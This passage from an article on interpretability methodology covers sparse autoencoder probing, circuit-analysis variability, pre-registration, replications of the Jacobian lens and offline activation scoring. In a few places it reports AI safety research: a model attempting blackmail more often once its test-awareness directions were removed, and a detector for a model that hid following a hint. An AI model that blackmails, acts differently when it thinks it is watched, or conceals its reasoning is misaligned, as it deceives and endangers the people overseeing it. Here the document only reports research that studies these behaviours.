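Autoencoders did help with inspecting data. One feature picked out sentences in a grammar dataset that were ungrammatical but labeled as correct. Logistic regression also found such sentences, though the single feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled examples.

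### How early wins disappeared

These results initially looked positive. Kantamneni and Engels, the study's two lead authors, titled an earlier post "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" but changed the title when the results became much more negative. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they had wanted autoencoders to win, and describe how several apparent successes disappeared.

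On some datasets with many wrong labels, autoencoder probes beat the baselines when the researchers took the best test score. When they selected by validation score instead, they could no longer reliably pick the better method. Another apparent success depended on a weak baseline. Probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each feature's maximum over all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only one token. When the baseline could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%. If the team had stopped at its first success in either case, it could have published a positive finding in good faith.

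The DeepMind team released its results as informal notes because it didn't consider them a good fit for a paper. Posting such notes is one way to keep negative results from being lost. Negative results can also pass peer review, as those of Kantamneni and colleagues did at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

### A change of priorities and the replies

After its experiments, the DeepMind team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. It turned to comparing models, studying model organisms of deception, and interpreting models that reason at length. Smith and colleagues said their own probing results alone would not have justified this shift. They also cited negative results from others on probing, unlearning and steering, and argued that a major advance should have produced clear successes more easily. They speculated that the field had over-invested in autoencoders,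 but still expected them to be useful for exploring unexplained behavior.

Several researchers replied that the tasks were too narrow. Sam Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalize better. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether autoencoders find the right concepts. He preferred to test autoencoders on tasks where people use their understanding of the features, such as stopping a classifier of professions from relying on gender without any data labeled by gender. But he acknowledged that deleting gendered words also works well on that task, so it had been easier than it seemed.

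A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's post gave more specific reasons why an ideal autoencoder could fail. The study used layer 20 for every dataset, and the relevant concept may not have been represented there. A complex concept might also consist of more features than the probe was allowed to use. Ordinary probes can make up for both problems by combining many weak cues. Another participant accepted the point about layers but doubted that it made much difference.

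These objections limit what the results show about discovering unknown features, but the original prediction still failed. A practitioner who already had labels had little reason to add these autoencoders to an ordinary probe. The DeepMind team also stressed the size of the gap. If harmful intent can be read almost perfectly from activations but the autoencoder's features don't capture it, those features are a poor guide to something people need to detect.

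A later commercial study, Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), did find an advantage for autoencoder probes. It compared probes that find personal information, such as names and addresses, in messages to an AI agent run by the Japanese company Rakuten. For privacy reasons, the probes could be trained only on synthetic messages, but they had to work on real ones. On real messages, autoencoder probes missed fewer items than probes on raw activations, including raw-activation probes that could combine information across tokens.

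Goodfire suggests that the shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger than in earlier studies. Its autoencoder also had a smaller dictionary relative to the model, and its probes classified single tokens instead of whole prompts. Much of the text was Japanese, and the autoencoder probes had no advantage in the English-only comparison. The study is a reason not to generalize the negative results to every task. But Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and outsiders can't rerun the test because Rakuten's data is private. A much smaller language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task also matched the autoencoder probes on one measure and beat them on another.

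### The same model, thousands of analyses

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* shows how a few choices can reverse a conclusion. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) systematically measured the effect of such choices for circuits, which are subsets of a model's internal connections that are supposed to account for some behavior. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work, and circuits are an obvious candidate for such documentation. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and tool would file the same explanation.

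Mahale studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". He varied seven choices, using only options from published implementations. Before the main run, he fixed the analysis plan and the criteria for success in a public, dated record. The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one search method crashed in the software library, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit.

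A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers do the work and how many components take part, such as "early layers, distributed". The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations give different statements. If n_c of the N combinations give statement c, it is

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

F was 0.73, far above the registered threshold of 0.20. With nine different statements, the highest possible value is about 0.89. The most common statement, with 41% of the combinations, attributed the behavior to early layers, and the second most common, with 28%, to late layers.

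The table shows how much of the flip rate remains when all analysts make the same choice on one point. This indicates whether agreeing on a standard for the most important choice would solve the problem.

| Choice that all analysts share | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| Metric for scoring the circuit | 0.59 |
| Way of disabling components | 0.70 |
| Search method | 0.70 |
| Threshold for the circuit's size | 0.71 |
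| Type of altered prompt | 0.71 |
| Prompt wording | 0.72 |
| Random seed | 0.73 |

Even the metric, the most influential choice, removes less than a fifth of the disagreement.

The flip rate of 0.73 partly reflects differences in circuit size, because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections and the statements mention size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the rate fell to 0.27. But that average includes very large circuits, which all received the same statement. Among circuits of up to 2,000 connections, the rate at each size was between 0.34 and 0.58. The circuits agreed on which sentences they completed correctly hardly more often than chance, so they were not one mechanism described in different ways.

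The study covers one small model and one task. It provides no direct evidence about probes, though a probing study involves many similar choices, including the layer, token position, training data and score.

### What pre-registration prevents

Psychologists faced this problem earlier. Mahale cites a 2011 paper by Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who argued that undisclosed flexibility in analysis lets researchers present almost anything as statistically significant. A common remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis, planned analysis and criterion for success before they see the data that will test the hypothesis.

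For a probing study, the plan would name the model, datasets, layers, token positions, baselines and threshold, and say what result would count as failure. Researchers could not choose among five analyses after seeing the results, or move the threshold to just below their score. In the arithmetic above, fixing the plan in advance brings the share of true findings back up from 33% to 64%. It can't raise the share further, because the remaining errors come from ordinary false positives and from how few of the hypotheses were true.

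A registered plan doesn't ensure publication, but a public record lets others notice that a planned study never appeared. Mahale went further and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each outcome. He also kept a dated log of deviations from the plan, which records whether he decided on each one before or after seeing the affected result.

Pre-registration can't fix a bad measurement. Someone could have pre-registered Reblitz-Richardson's test at the wrong token, followed the plan exactly and reported a meaningless null result.

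A registered criterion can also be the wrong one. Mahale predicted that the filed statements would disagree by at least 0.10 more than the circuits' actual behavior did. The overall gap was 0.33, which met the criterion, but the gap was below 0.10 at 6 of the 10 circuit sizes and negative at 5 of them. Similarly, circuits from the search looked less stable than random ones overall (flip rates of 0.73 and 0.68), but more stable when Mahale compared circuits of equal size (0.27 and 0.42). He reported both the registered results and the breakdowns that undercut them. A plan should therefore require authors to report the registered analysis without forbidding others.

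Registering a plan in advance is less convincing in interpretability than in a clinical trial, where the data don't exist yet. With an open model, anyone can compute the activations in an afternoon, look at the result and then register it as a prediction. A dated plan is more convincing if the data that test it become available only after registration, for example from a newly released model or from test prompts that another group writes and keeps private. It also helps if an independent registry holds the plan, since authors can set the dates in their own code repository.

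### Leaving exploration free

Much of the work in this field is exploratory, and a fixed plan would get in its way. The DeepMind team had not planned to check its harmless prompts for question marks. It found them after noticing that one feature separated the classes suspiciously well and looking at what that feature responded to. Circuit size turned out to matter more than any single choice Mahale had planned to study, but his registered criteria did not hold it constant. Researchers who had to specify every analysis in advance would either miss such things or register plans so broad that they ruled nothing out.

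In exploratory work, a team that has tried 30 features and four ways of combining tokens should say so, because readers can then judge how surprising the best result is. The team can also describe what it found as a hypothesis. Testing that hypothesis takes fresh data and a fixed analysis, but usually only one comparison, so the plan can fit on a page. For the French translations, the plan would name the feature, the new languages and the AUROC below which the team would conclude that the feature detects only English.

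## One claim repeated by others: the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced a new lens and made a much larger claim about what it reveals. They argue that a language model has a small set of representations that it can put into words, keep active on request and reason with, while most of its processing happens outside this set. They compare the set to the "global workspace" that one theory of consciousness places in the brain, a hub whose contents many processes can use at once. They take no position on whether models experience anything.

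The experiments used Claude models, whose weights are private. Gurnee and colleagues released their code and prompts, so others can repeat the method, but only on different models. When a repetition fails, the claim may be wrong, or it may be true of Claude and not of the other model.

### An average derivative

The logit lens treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last one. This goes wrong if the model stores a concept in one form halfway through and in another form at the end. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first converts the activation with a matrix:

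J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The derivative measures how much each number in the final residual stream at token t′ changes when someone slightly changes each number in the layer-ℓ activation at token t. E is an average over all tokens t, over the same and all later tokens t′, and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens. The readout is

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm is the model's own final rescaling, W_U is the matrix that gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, this is the logit lens.

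Suppose each activation has two numbers. The middle layers store "spider" in the first number, but the model's last step uses the first number to score "the" and the second to score "spider". For h = (3, 0), the logit lens therefore gives "the" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 0. If the later layers on average swap the two numbers, J_ℓ has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Then J_ℓ h = (0, 3), so the Jacobian lens gives "the" a score of 0 and "spider" a score of 3.

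The lens averages over many texts to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later, from what the activation does in one particular text. It can only identify concepts that have their own token, so "blackmail", for example, shows up as "black".

The J-lens's definition already links its readout to the model's next words, so the interesting cases are words the model never writes. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts, where each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets, though only by a modest margin on two. A concept counted as found if it ranked high at any layer, which is a lenient rule but equally lenient for both lenses.

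### The paper's claims and controls

When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. In its middle layers, the J-lens lists "spider". To test whether the model uses this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant". Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, a row of W_U J_ℓ. With the two directions as the columns of V,

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h

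V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so c holds the amounts of the two directions that best account for h, and σ swaps them. If h contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", h′ contains 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and the rest of h is unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6. Across 50 such prompts, the answer matching the swapped-in concept ranked first in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for Haiku 4.5.

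Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answer. If the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether any direction for the concept would have worked, whether or not the J-lens can read it. They derived a direction for each concept from average activations, without the lens, and split it into a part built from 25 J-lens directions and a remainder. The first part held only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed 61% of answers as predicted. Swapping the remainder changed 28%, and only 6% when they kept the concept's J-lens readings fixed.

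The best single piece of evidence may come from an arithmetic problem, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, because a second method supports the lens result. In Opus 4.5, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the lens readout at successively later layers. Shifting activations by average differences, which doesn't use the lens, changed the answer at the same depths.

The boldest claim is that only some kinds of thinking depend on these representations. Gurnee and colleagues took eight passages and, at the tokens of a question about each passage, replaced the direction for its language with the direction for another, such as Spanish with French. The model then named the wrong language, or an author who wrote in it, on nearly every trial. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a broader test, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token, excluding those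 for words the model was about to say. When they did this over a wide band of layers, performance on two-step reasoning fell to near zero, but performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly dropped. They used random directions as a control, and changes of equal size in a related experiment on descriptions of experience.

The controls also weakened some of the claims. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the readout. Without such an instruction, the target almost never appeared. But Gurnee and colleagues report in an appendix that just mentioning the concept worked nearly as well as the instruction, so much of the effect is priming rather than control over attention. They also tested whether a single swap would carry over to different questions about the same thing. It did in 42 of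 48 cases for countries but in none of 48 for number words. They cannot tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them along directions that the lens misses.

### Repetitions on open models

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review the paper publicly and sent him a draft in advance. His group repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They fitted the lens on 25 passages instead of 1,000. That is probably enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that a lens fitted on ten passages beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. A member of the group released a collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, that includes a lens for this model made the same way.

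Nanda considers the paper strong evidence that models have a working memory for intermediate results, which the lens roughly approximates. He also examined a rival explanation of the swaps, in which a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine something like "Frenchness" with "capital city" and never compute "France" as a separate step. "France" and "Paris" would then share a component, and swapping either should work about equally well. In Claude's middle layers, swapping the intermediate concept worked better, which is evidence against this explanation. But on some of the Qwen prompts Nanda looked at, the two swaps were about equally effective, so the swap on those prompts is not evidence that the model reasons in two steps.

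The group also found a new pattern in Qwen. After ambiguous lines, such as one that could be either prose or verse, the lens often listed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean". Steering against these tokens made the model worse at identifying the type of text. The group calls this preliminary because steering can also just damage a model.

Nanda thinks the lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses and less so for validating them. He expects false positives and would like data on how common they are. He also questions a safety experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words like "fake" and "scenario" while Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity for blackmail. The share of replies that mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Nanda points out that removing these directions may simply stop the model from writing such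 words, which would itself affect what it does next.

The most detailed repetition on smaller models is in *JLence*, a public code repository. Its developer rebuilt the method from a description in a blog post and ran it on a laptop with two Qwen2.5 models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion). According to *JLence*, five of six findings held.

| Finding | Result | What it bears on |
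|---|---|---|
| The code computes the lens correctly | Held | The implementation only |
| "Paris" appears earlier than in the logit lens | Held | Reading intermediate results |
| One France-to-China swap changes several facts | Held | Use by the model |
| Readouts pass through three zones of layers | Held | Where the workspace lies |
| Spoken answers differ from internal words | Held, as anecdotes | Little |
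| Removing J-lens directions harms only reasoning | Failed | Selectivity |

The count of five successes is generous, because one is a check of the code and *JLence* describes another as anecdotal. The "Paris" result comes from a single prompt, which asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In the larger Gemma model, "Paris" topped the J-lens readout at layer 25 of 42, six layers before it topped the logit lens readout, with "France" close behind. But the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the model could have reached "Paris" by association with the tower, without first identifying the country as France.

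The swap is better evidence because it did more than push a single word toward the output. The same France-to-China exchange raised the larger Gemma model's probability for "Beijing" as the capital to 0.42, for "Mandarin" as the language to 0.64 and for "Asia" as the continent to 0.96.

### GPT-2 and token frequency

The results of an independent test on GPT-2 seem at first to clearly refute the claim. The test applied the logit lens and the J-lens to 60 prompts and recorded how high each lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested. Its median ranks ran from 1 to 43, while the J-lens had median ranks in the thousands in the early layers. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens did better at one of 23 layers, where the two ranks were 220 and 221.

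The samples were small, but that probably doesn't explain the result, because the outcome barely changed when the tester fitted the lens on 150 sequences instead of 30. Leaving out the first tokens of each sequence, where activations can be abnormally large, improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, but the J-lens still lost everywhere.

The measure, next-token prediction, is the bigger problem. Gurnee and colleagues report that on their own models, too, the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this an advantage, because a lens that skips to the output hides the steps before it. Given their results, the J-lens's loss on GPT-2 by this measure is to be expected. GPT-2 also suits the logit lens unusually well, as the developers of another lens noted in 2023.

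The tester also looked one to five tokens ahead, which is closer to what the J-lens averages over. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave the tokens that followed a log probability 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, a factor of at least 3,000. This is a weakness, but the paper's main claim is about concepts that a model uses without saying them. A fair test of that claim needs problems that the model can solve in several steps, and GPT-2 may be too weak for them. Given this result, the lens can be relied on only in models where someone has shown that it works.

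The same experiments exposed a general problem with rank measures. A few tokens, such as commas and "the", make up a large share of text. Suppose half of the tokens a model predicts are among the 200 most frequent. A readout that ignored the activation and always listed tokens by frequency would then have a median rank of about 200 or better, out of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

Both lenses add a constant to each token's score. The constant varies by token but is the same for both lenses, and in GPT-2 it correlates at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. When the tester subtracted it, the median rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A random ordering would give about 25,000. Token frequency therefore accounted for most of the apparent skill of both lenses at this layer, although the logit lens still did better than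 the J-lens.

The test could easily have produced a false success. When the tester kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the J-lens came out ahead at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of the same nine filler tokens. An easy way to catch this is to look at the tokens a readout lists. A more systematic check is to compare a word's rank on one prompt with its rank on unrelated prompts.

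### Word lists on Kimi K3

Fireworks AI, a company that hosts open models, needed that check. It applied the J-lens to two models it offers customers, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-9B. For each of the ten example prompts released with Anthropic's paper, it drew up two lists of related words. A list counted as found if any of its words reached the top ten at any token and any sampled layer. Kimi scored 20 out of 20 and Qwen scored 19. Fireworks concludes that the results carry over to other architectures.

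Kimi's perfect score means little, because Fireworks had chosen the lists using Kimi's own readouts. Qwen is the held-out case, and interpreting its result requires knowing how often a list would get a hit on an unrelated prompt. Suppose that chance is 2% at each combination of token and layer. A ten-token reply read at four layers has 40 combinations, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. With 100 tokens, it is over 99.9%. The true figures are lower because neighboring readouts resemble each other, but lists with common entries such as "answer" or "2" could still get a hit on almost any prompt.

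The missing null is therefore every list scored on every other prompt. Twenty lists and ten prompts give 200 scores, of which 20 are for a list on its own prompt and 180 for a list on someone else's. Fireworks already had the readouts, so this would only have meant looking up more words. If unrelated lists were found 95% of the time, a score of at least 19 out of 20 would come up by luck in 74% of cases. If they were found half the time, it would come up about once in 50,000. The published score is compatible with both. (The two arithmetic prompts should share vocabulary, so their lists are not a fair null for each other.)

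A second Fireworks test has the same gap and a looser rule, which counts the top 50 words. It used 40 more lists and looked separately at the user's message, the formatting around it, and the start of the reply. Kimi scored 100% in all three places. These identical scores can't show where the signals are, although Fireworks presents them as an answer to that question. A hit in the user's message may also just be a word the user typed.

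One pair of prompts does include the null. Kimi copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" twice, once while told to work out 3² − 2 and once while told to concentrate on citrus fruits. In the arithmetic run, arithmetic words reached the top ten at 9 of 10 token positions and citrus words at none. In the citrus run, citrus words reached the top ten at 8 of 10 positions and arithmetic words at none. Neither frequency nor the copied text can explain this difference, so the readout must depend on the earlier instruction.

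The pair doesn't show that Kimi was following the instruction. In Claude, mentioning a concept works nearly as well as an instruction, so "orange" and "lemon" could have appeared just because the prompt mentions "citrus fruits". The arithmetic run is somewhat stronger evidence, because 9 and 7, the intermediate and final results, don't occur in the prompt. A third prompt that mentions citrus fruits and tells the model to ignore them would help separate the two explanations. On Qwen, the comparison failed as a control, because the model wrote about lemon zest in one run and worked out the sum in the other.

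The lens also failed to show 21 and 42 in Qwen on the longer arithmetic problem, because Qwen's tokenizer splits both numbers into separate digits and the lens can only list single tokens. This limits what the lens can show, but it is not evidence against the idea of a workspace. When a word is missing from a readout, researchers should first check whether it has its own token.

### Two detectors

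A reader of the paper ran a more demanding test and posted the results in a public comment. The test used a released lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect, on held-out data, when a model organism had followed a hint without admitting it. The reader had registered in advance how far the lens had to beat a TF-IDF classifier. The lens scored 0.746 and the classifier 0.690, a smaller gap than the registered margin. This supports Nanda's view that a reading from the lens needs confirmation by other means. It doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who never claimed that the lens beats reading the transcript.

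The same test was meant to measure false positives. Each control input was the same question without the hint, and it carried over the label of its hinted twin. The lens scored 0.591 on these, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.659, which the reader calls chance. If the score is an AUROC, chance for random labels is 0.5, and the interval excludes it. (If it is an accuracy, chance is the share of the more common label, which could well be 0.59.)

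However, the labels in this design record whether the model followed the hint on the twin question, so they are not random. A model may follow hints more often on questions it finds hard, and difficulty can be detected without the hint. A readout that tracked difficulty would then score above 0.5 on the controls, although they contain nothing hidden. The readout should instead be compared with the score achievable from the questions alone, which running a TF-IDF classifier on the same controls would help to estimate.

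On that interpretation, 0.591 is a baseline for the main result, and only the difference between 0.591 and 0.746 can reflect the hidden behavior. The interpretation also weakens another of the reader's findings, that the signal survived when the model's written reasoning was removed. The score in that condition was 0.620, which is within the interval for controls with nothing to detect.

In *jspace lenses*, the developer solarkyle tried a different use of the lens, which was to predict from features of the readout whether a model's answer to a trivia question is wrong. A classifier trained on one Gemma 4 model had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.78 on other Gemma models. To be useful, it would have to predict errors better than the models' own output probabilities do. The released data include those probabilities for 500 questions per model, so others can make the comparison. Even if the classifier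 were clearly better, that would only show that the readout carries information about errors, which doesn't require a workspace.

### Failures that count against the claim

A failed repetition counts against a claim when the claim predicts success under the conditions tested. The failures on GPT-2, split numbers and hidden hints don't meet that standard. The sixth test in *JLence* comes much closer, because if reasoning depends on a small set of J-lens directions, removing them should harm reasoning more than removing random directions does.

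*JLence* removed 40 fixed directions across layers 15 to 32 of the instruction-tuned 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and compared the result with that of removing a matched random set.

| Abilities tested | Loss without J-lens directions | Loss without random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step reasoning | 35.6% | 31.8% |
| Automatic abilities | 17.4% | 42.9% |

*JLence* concludes that the effect is not selective, because reasoning suffered about equally in both cases. But with the J-lens directions, reasoning suffered twice as much as automatic abilities, while with the random directions, automatic abilities suffered more. This is the pattern the paper predicts. The 43% loss in the random control is also suspiciously large. Forty random directions hold on average about 1% of the squared length of an activation with 3,584 numbers, which suggests that something else went wrong.

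Another version of the test is more damaging to the claim, because it is closer to the paper's own method. Here *JLence* removed whichever J-lens directions were most active at each token. Reasoning held up or even improved, and random directions did at least as much harm. The language swap failed as well. Exchanging Spanish for French changed the model's answer about the language, as in Claude, but it also made the model continue the passage in French. (Gurnee and colleagues made the exchange only at the tokens of the question, so a swap at more positions could have this effect.)

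The control for the France-to-China swap applied the same swap to a question about Germany, where the answer should have stayed "Berlin". It did in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in the smallest Qwen model the probability of "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008, and in the larger Gemma model the probability of "Beijing" rose to 0.72. In those two models, the direction for "France" seems to represent something more like "European country". The swap still shows that later layers use the direction, but not that the lens has labeled it correctly.

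*JLence* attributes the failures of selectivity to model size, since Claude models are much larger. Gurnee and colleagues also list the effect of size as an open question. Size is a plausible explanation but not a complete one, because the Germany control held at 7 billion parameters and failed at 9 billion. Those two models come from different families, however. A poor lens may also explain the failures. To fit the larger Gemma model into a laptop's memory, the instructions in *JLence* call for averaging the derivatives over 8 fragments of 16 tokens, or 128 tokens in total. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the smallest sample that produced a lens consistently better than the others had ten times as many tokens.

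These failures don't undermine the results on Claude, but they count against the paper's title, which makes a general claim about language models. If model size explains the failures, then above some size, removing J-lens directions must harm reasoning more than a random control does. Qwen 3.6 27B is the obvious model to test this on, because a properly fitted lens for it is already public.

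## Released artifacts and scoring models too large to run

A public lens lets researchers test new claims without fitting a lens themselves. To check a published claim, they need other artifacts, such as the scores, the activations or the exact version of the model. The more of these the original team releases, the more kinds of error an outsider can find.

### Four levels of checking

Someone checking a result can recompute the statistics from released scores, refit the probe on stored activations, rerun the model to extract the activations again, or repeat the study on new data.

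| Check | Artifacts needed | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute | A score and a label for every test item | Arithmetic mistakes, missing or too narrow margins of error, an average that hides a weak subgroup |
| Refit | Stored activations, labels, the split, fitting code | Leakage, a layer picked on the test set, dependence on one random seed, weak baselines |
| Re-extract | The exact weights, tokenized prompts, extraction code | Wrong layer, token or model version, damaged files |
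| Repeat | A precise description of the method | Confounds in the original texts, lucky results, claims that are too broad |

The prompts and labels are worth releasing in any case, since they take up little space and let anyone train a text-only classifier, as Garg did.

If recomputing, refitting or re-extracting gives a different result, something probably went wrong in the original study or in the check. A failure on new data is harder to interpret because the claim may hold only under the original conditions, as with the Jacobian lens on smaller models. A result can also pass the first three checks and still be wrong about what the probe detects. For example, refitting a probe on Sahoo and colleagues' three reasoning benchmarks should give 100% again, because the confound is in the texts.

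Outsiders can't do even simple checks if a team releases only averages. Jayabahu released code and aggregate results for the game with allies and rivals, but no weights, probe coefficients or activations. The records also lack the exact number of test trials for each role and label, so the main results for individual runs have no margins of error. A list of scores for the roughly 300 test trials in each run would have fixed this and needed only a few kilobytes.

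A list of individual scores would also have helped settle whether the probe that ranks truth backwards follows the prescribed answer or the model's own. The two differ only on trials where the model makes a mistake, and a checker could have looked at the scores for those trials. To get the scores now, a checker would have to train new models with the published code. If the results then differed, it would be hard to tell whether the original analysis was wrong or the new models had learned something else. Jayabahu lists these gaps.

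### A study with nearly complete records

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) kept much fuller records of a study that found nothing. Sion tested whether a model that chooses between two paths also represents where the path it rejects would have led. Each prompt gives the rules of a small invented world with two branching paths, A and B, and rewards at their ends. The model, Gemma 4 31B, answers with one letter. A probe must then use the activation just before that answer to identify the second state on the rejected path from six candidates.

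Sion settled the following before looking at the test results:

- the model, down to the revision of its public weights, the number format and the chat template
- 4,800 worlds for development and 4,800 for the test, from different random seeds, with no names or prompts in common
- 16 trained predictors, including the baselines
- the criterion, which required the probe to beat four baselines on at least 180 pairs of worlds, with each 95% interval for the difference entirely above zero

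Sion then ran Gemma on the test worlds and saved 62 vectors for each, all from the last token of the prompt. Twenty repeat runs gave the same vectors down to the last bit. To check that the saved vectors corresponded to the model's actual answers, Sion also computed the model's token scores from them. These came within 0.20 of the scores the model had produced, inside the tolerance of 0.25.

Sion published a SHA-256 hash of each important file. The hash is a 256-bit number computed from the file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so an author who publishes the hash is committed to the file without having to release it.

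Sion opened the test data once, and the evaluation took 30 seconds on an ordinary processor. The probe was right in both worlds for 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 2.8% for random guessing. A baseline using only seven features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%. The probe failed three of the four comparisons.

Sion went back to the development data to find out why the probe had failed, and did not use the test data again. The project's records describe several errors, all of which Sion found. The table shows what an outsider would have needed to find them.

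| Error | What a checker would need |
|---|---|
| The original target always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt | Prompts and labels |
| A planned chance level of 25% was too low | The scoring rule and a simulation |
| The probe could not read even names printed in the prompt | Stored activations |
| The state on the rejected path followed from the one on the chosen path | Stored activations and labels |

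Sion caught the problem with the original target in 300 pilot worlds and replaced the target before the study began. The plan for a follow-up, which used pairs of worlds with opposite correct answers, contained the wrong chance level. Two independent guesses between two options are both right 25% of the time. But a probe may give opposite answers in the two worlds for reasons unrelated to the truth. It is then right on both or wrong on both, and gets 50% of the pairs right by chance. In a simulation of this case, the planned test gave a false positive every time.

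The other two errors concern the probe. It compared the activation with a fixed vector for each candidate name, which didn't work even for names stated in the prompt. Simple linear probes could read other things from the activations, such as the model's choice, with 97% to 100% accuracy, so the failed test was evidence about this probe, not about Gemma. An improved probe got 68.8% of development pairs right. But there were only two states at that depth, one on each path, so knowing the chosen state was enough to infer the other. A control that made this inference got 81.8%.

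For the follow-up, Sion built pairs of worlds in which the chosen path stayed the same and only the continuation of the rejected path changed. In the decisive version, the vectors for the candidate names were identical in both worlds, so they could not reveal the answer. As a positive control, the new probe identified the first state on the chosen path with 88.6% accuracy. On the rejected path its accuracy was 52.1%, where chance is 50% (p = 0.18). Sion calls this result exploratory and did not run a final test, because even 600 new families of worlds would have given only about 0.35 power to detect an effect that small.

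The public repository has the program that generates the worlds, the code for capture and analysis, the trained probes and the record of decisions. It has only hashes of the two activation sets, which are about 3.4 GB each, so an outsider who wants to refit the probe must re-extract the activations first. That is a small obstacle here, since the test capture cost Sion $0.75 in cloud computing. But the hashes can verify the new activations only if they match the originals bit for bit, which is unlikely on different hardware. Readers must also trust that the test data stayed locked, because Sion controlled both the data and the access log.

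### Offline scoring

Gemma 4 31B fits on a single GPU, but the largest open models do not. At 2 bytes per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 2 TB, so 25 GPUs with 80 GB each would be needed just to hold them. Most people who want to check a claim about such a model will have to use offline scoring, in which a team with enough hardware runs the model once and others work with the saved activations. It takes five steps:

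1. Fix the text. Save the exact sequence of tokens, including the markers that the chat template puts around each turn and any reply the model has already written.
2. Feed the finished text to the model in a batch job. This is called teacher forcing, because the model computes activations for every token without choosing any of them.
3. Save the activations for the chosen layers and tokens, and discard the rest.
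4. Record which text, token and layer each activation belongs to, along with the model's revision, the number format and a hash of the file.
5. Later, load the file on a small machine and apply the probe.

The method works because information in a language model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The activation at token 50 is therefore the same, apart from small rounding differences, whether the model is about to choose token 51 or the text already contains it. The batch job is also faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text in parallel but must generate new ones one at a time. To score activations of 7,168 numbers, a linear probe needs 7,168 multiplications per token, or about 14 billion for 2 million tokens, which a laptop can do in seconds.

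Most of the difficulty lies in saving the right numbers. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how this was done for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire adapted SGLang, a program for serving large models to many users. To run faster, SGLang joins tokens from unrelated texts into one long list and cuts long texts into chunks. Goodfire's code therefore has to work out which text and position each vector came from. A mistake would attach vectors to the wrong tokens, and the file would still look normal.

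The model also runs on eight GPUs, each of which computes part of each layer. If the code saves activations before the GPUs combine their results, the saved activations are incomplete. Goodfire avoids this by capturing the residual stream just after the layer's MLP adds its output, when the full vector is available.

The Kempner Institute's *Extract activations for interpretability*, a guide to the institute's software, shows some of the problems that can arise even in smaller jobs. In that software, "layers.5" refers to the residual stream after a layer, while "layers.5.mlp" refers only to what the MLP added. Both are vectors of the same length, so a probe fitted to one will run on the other without an error message and give meaningless scores. If a part of the model returns its output in an unexpected form, the software saves nothing and gives no warning. NumPy, the standard Python library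 for numerical data, doesn't support the common 16-bit format bfloat16, so users must either convert the activations to 32 bits, which doubles the file size, or save them in another file format.

### How much space activations take

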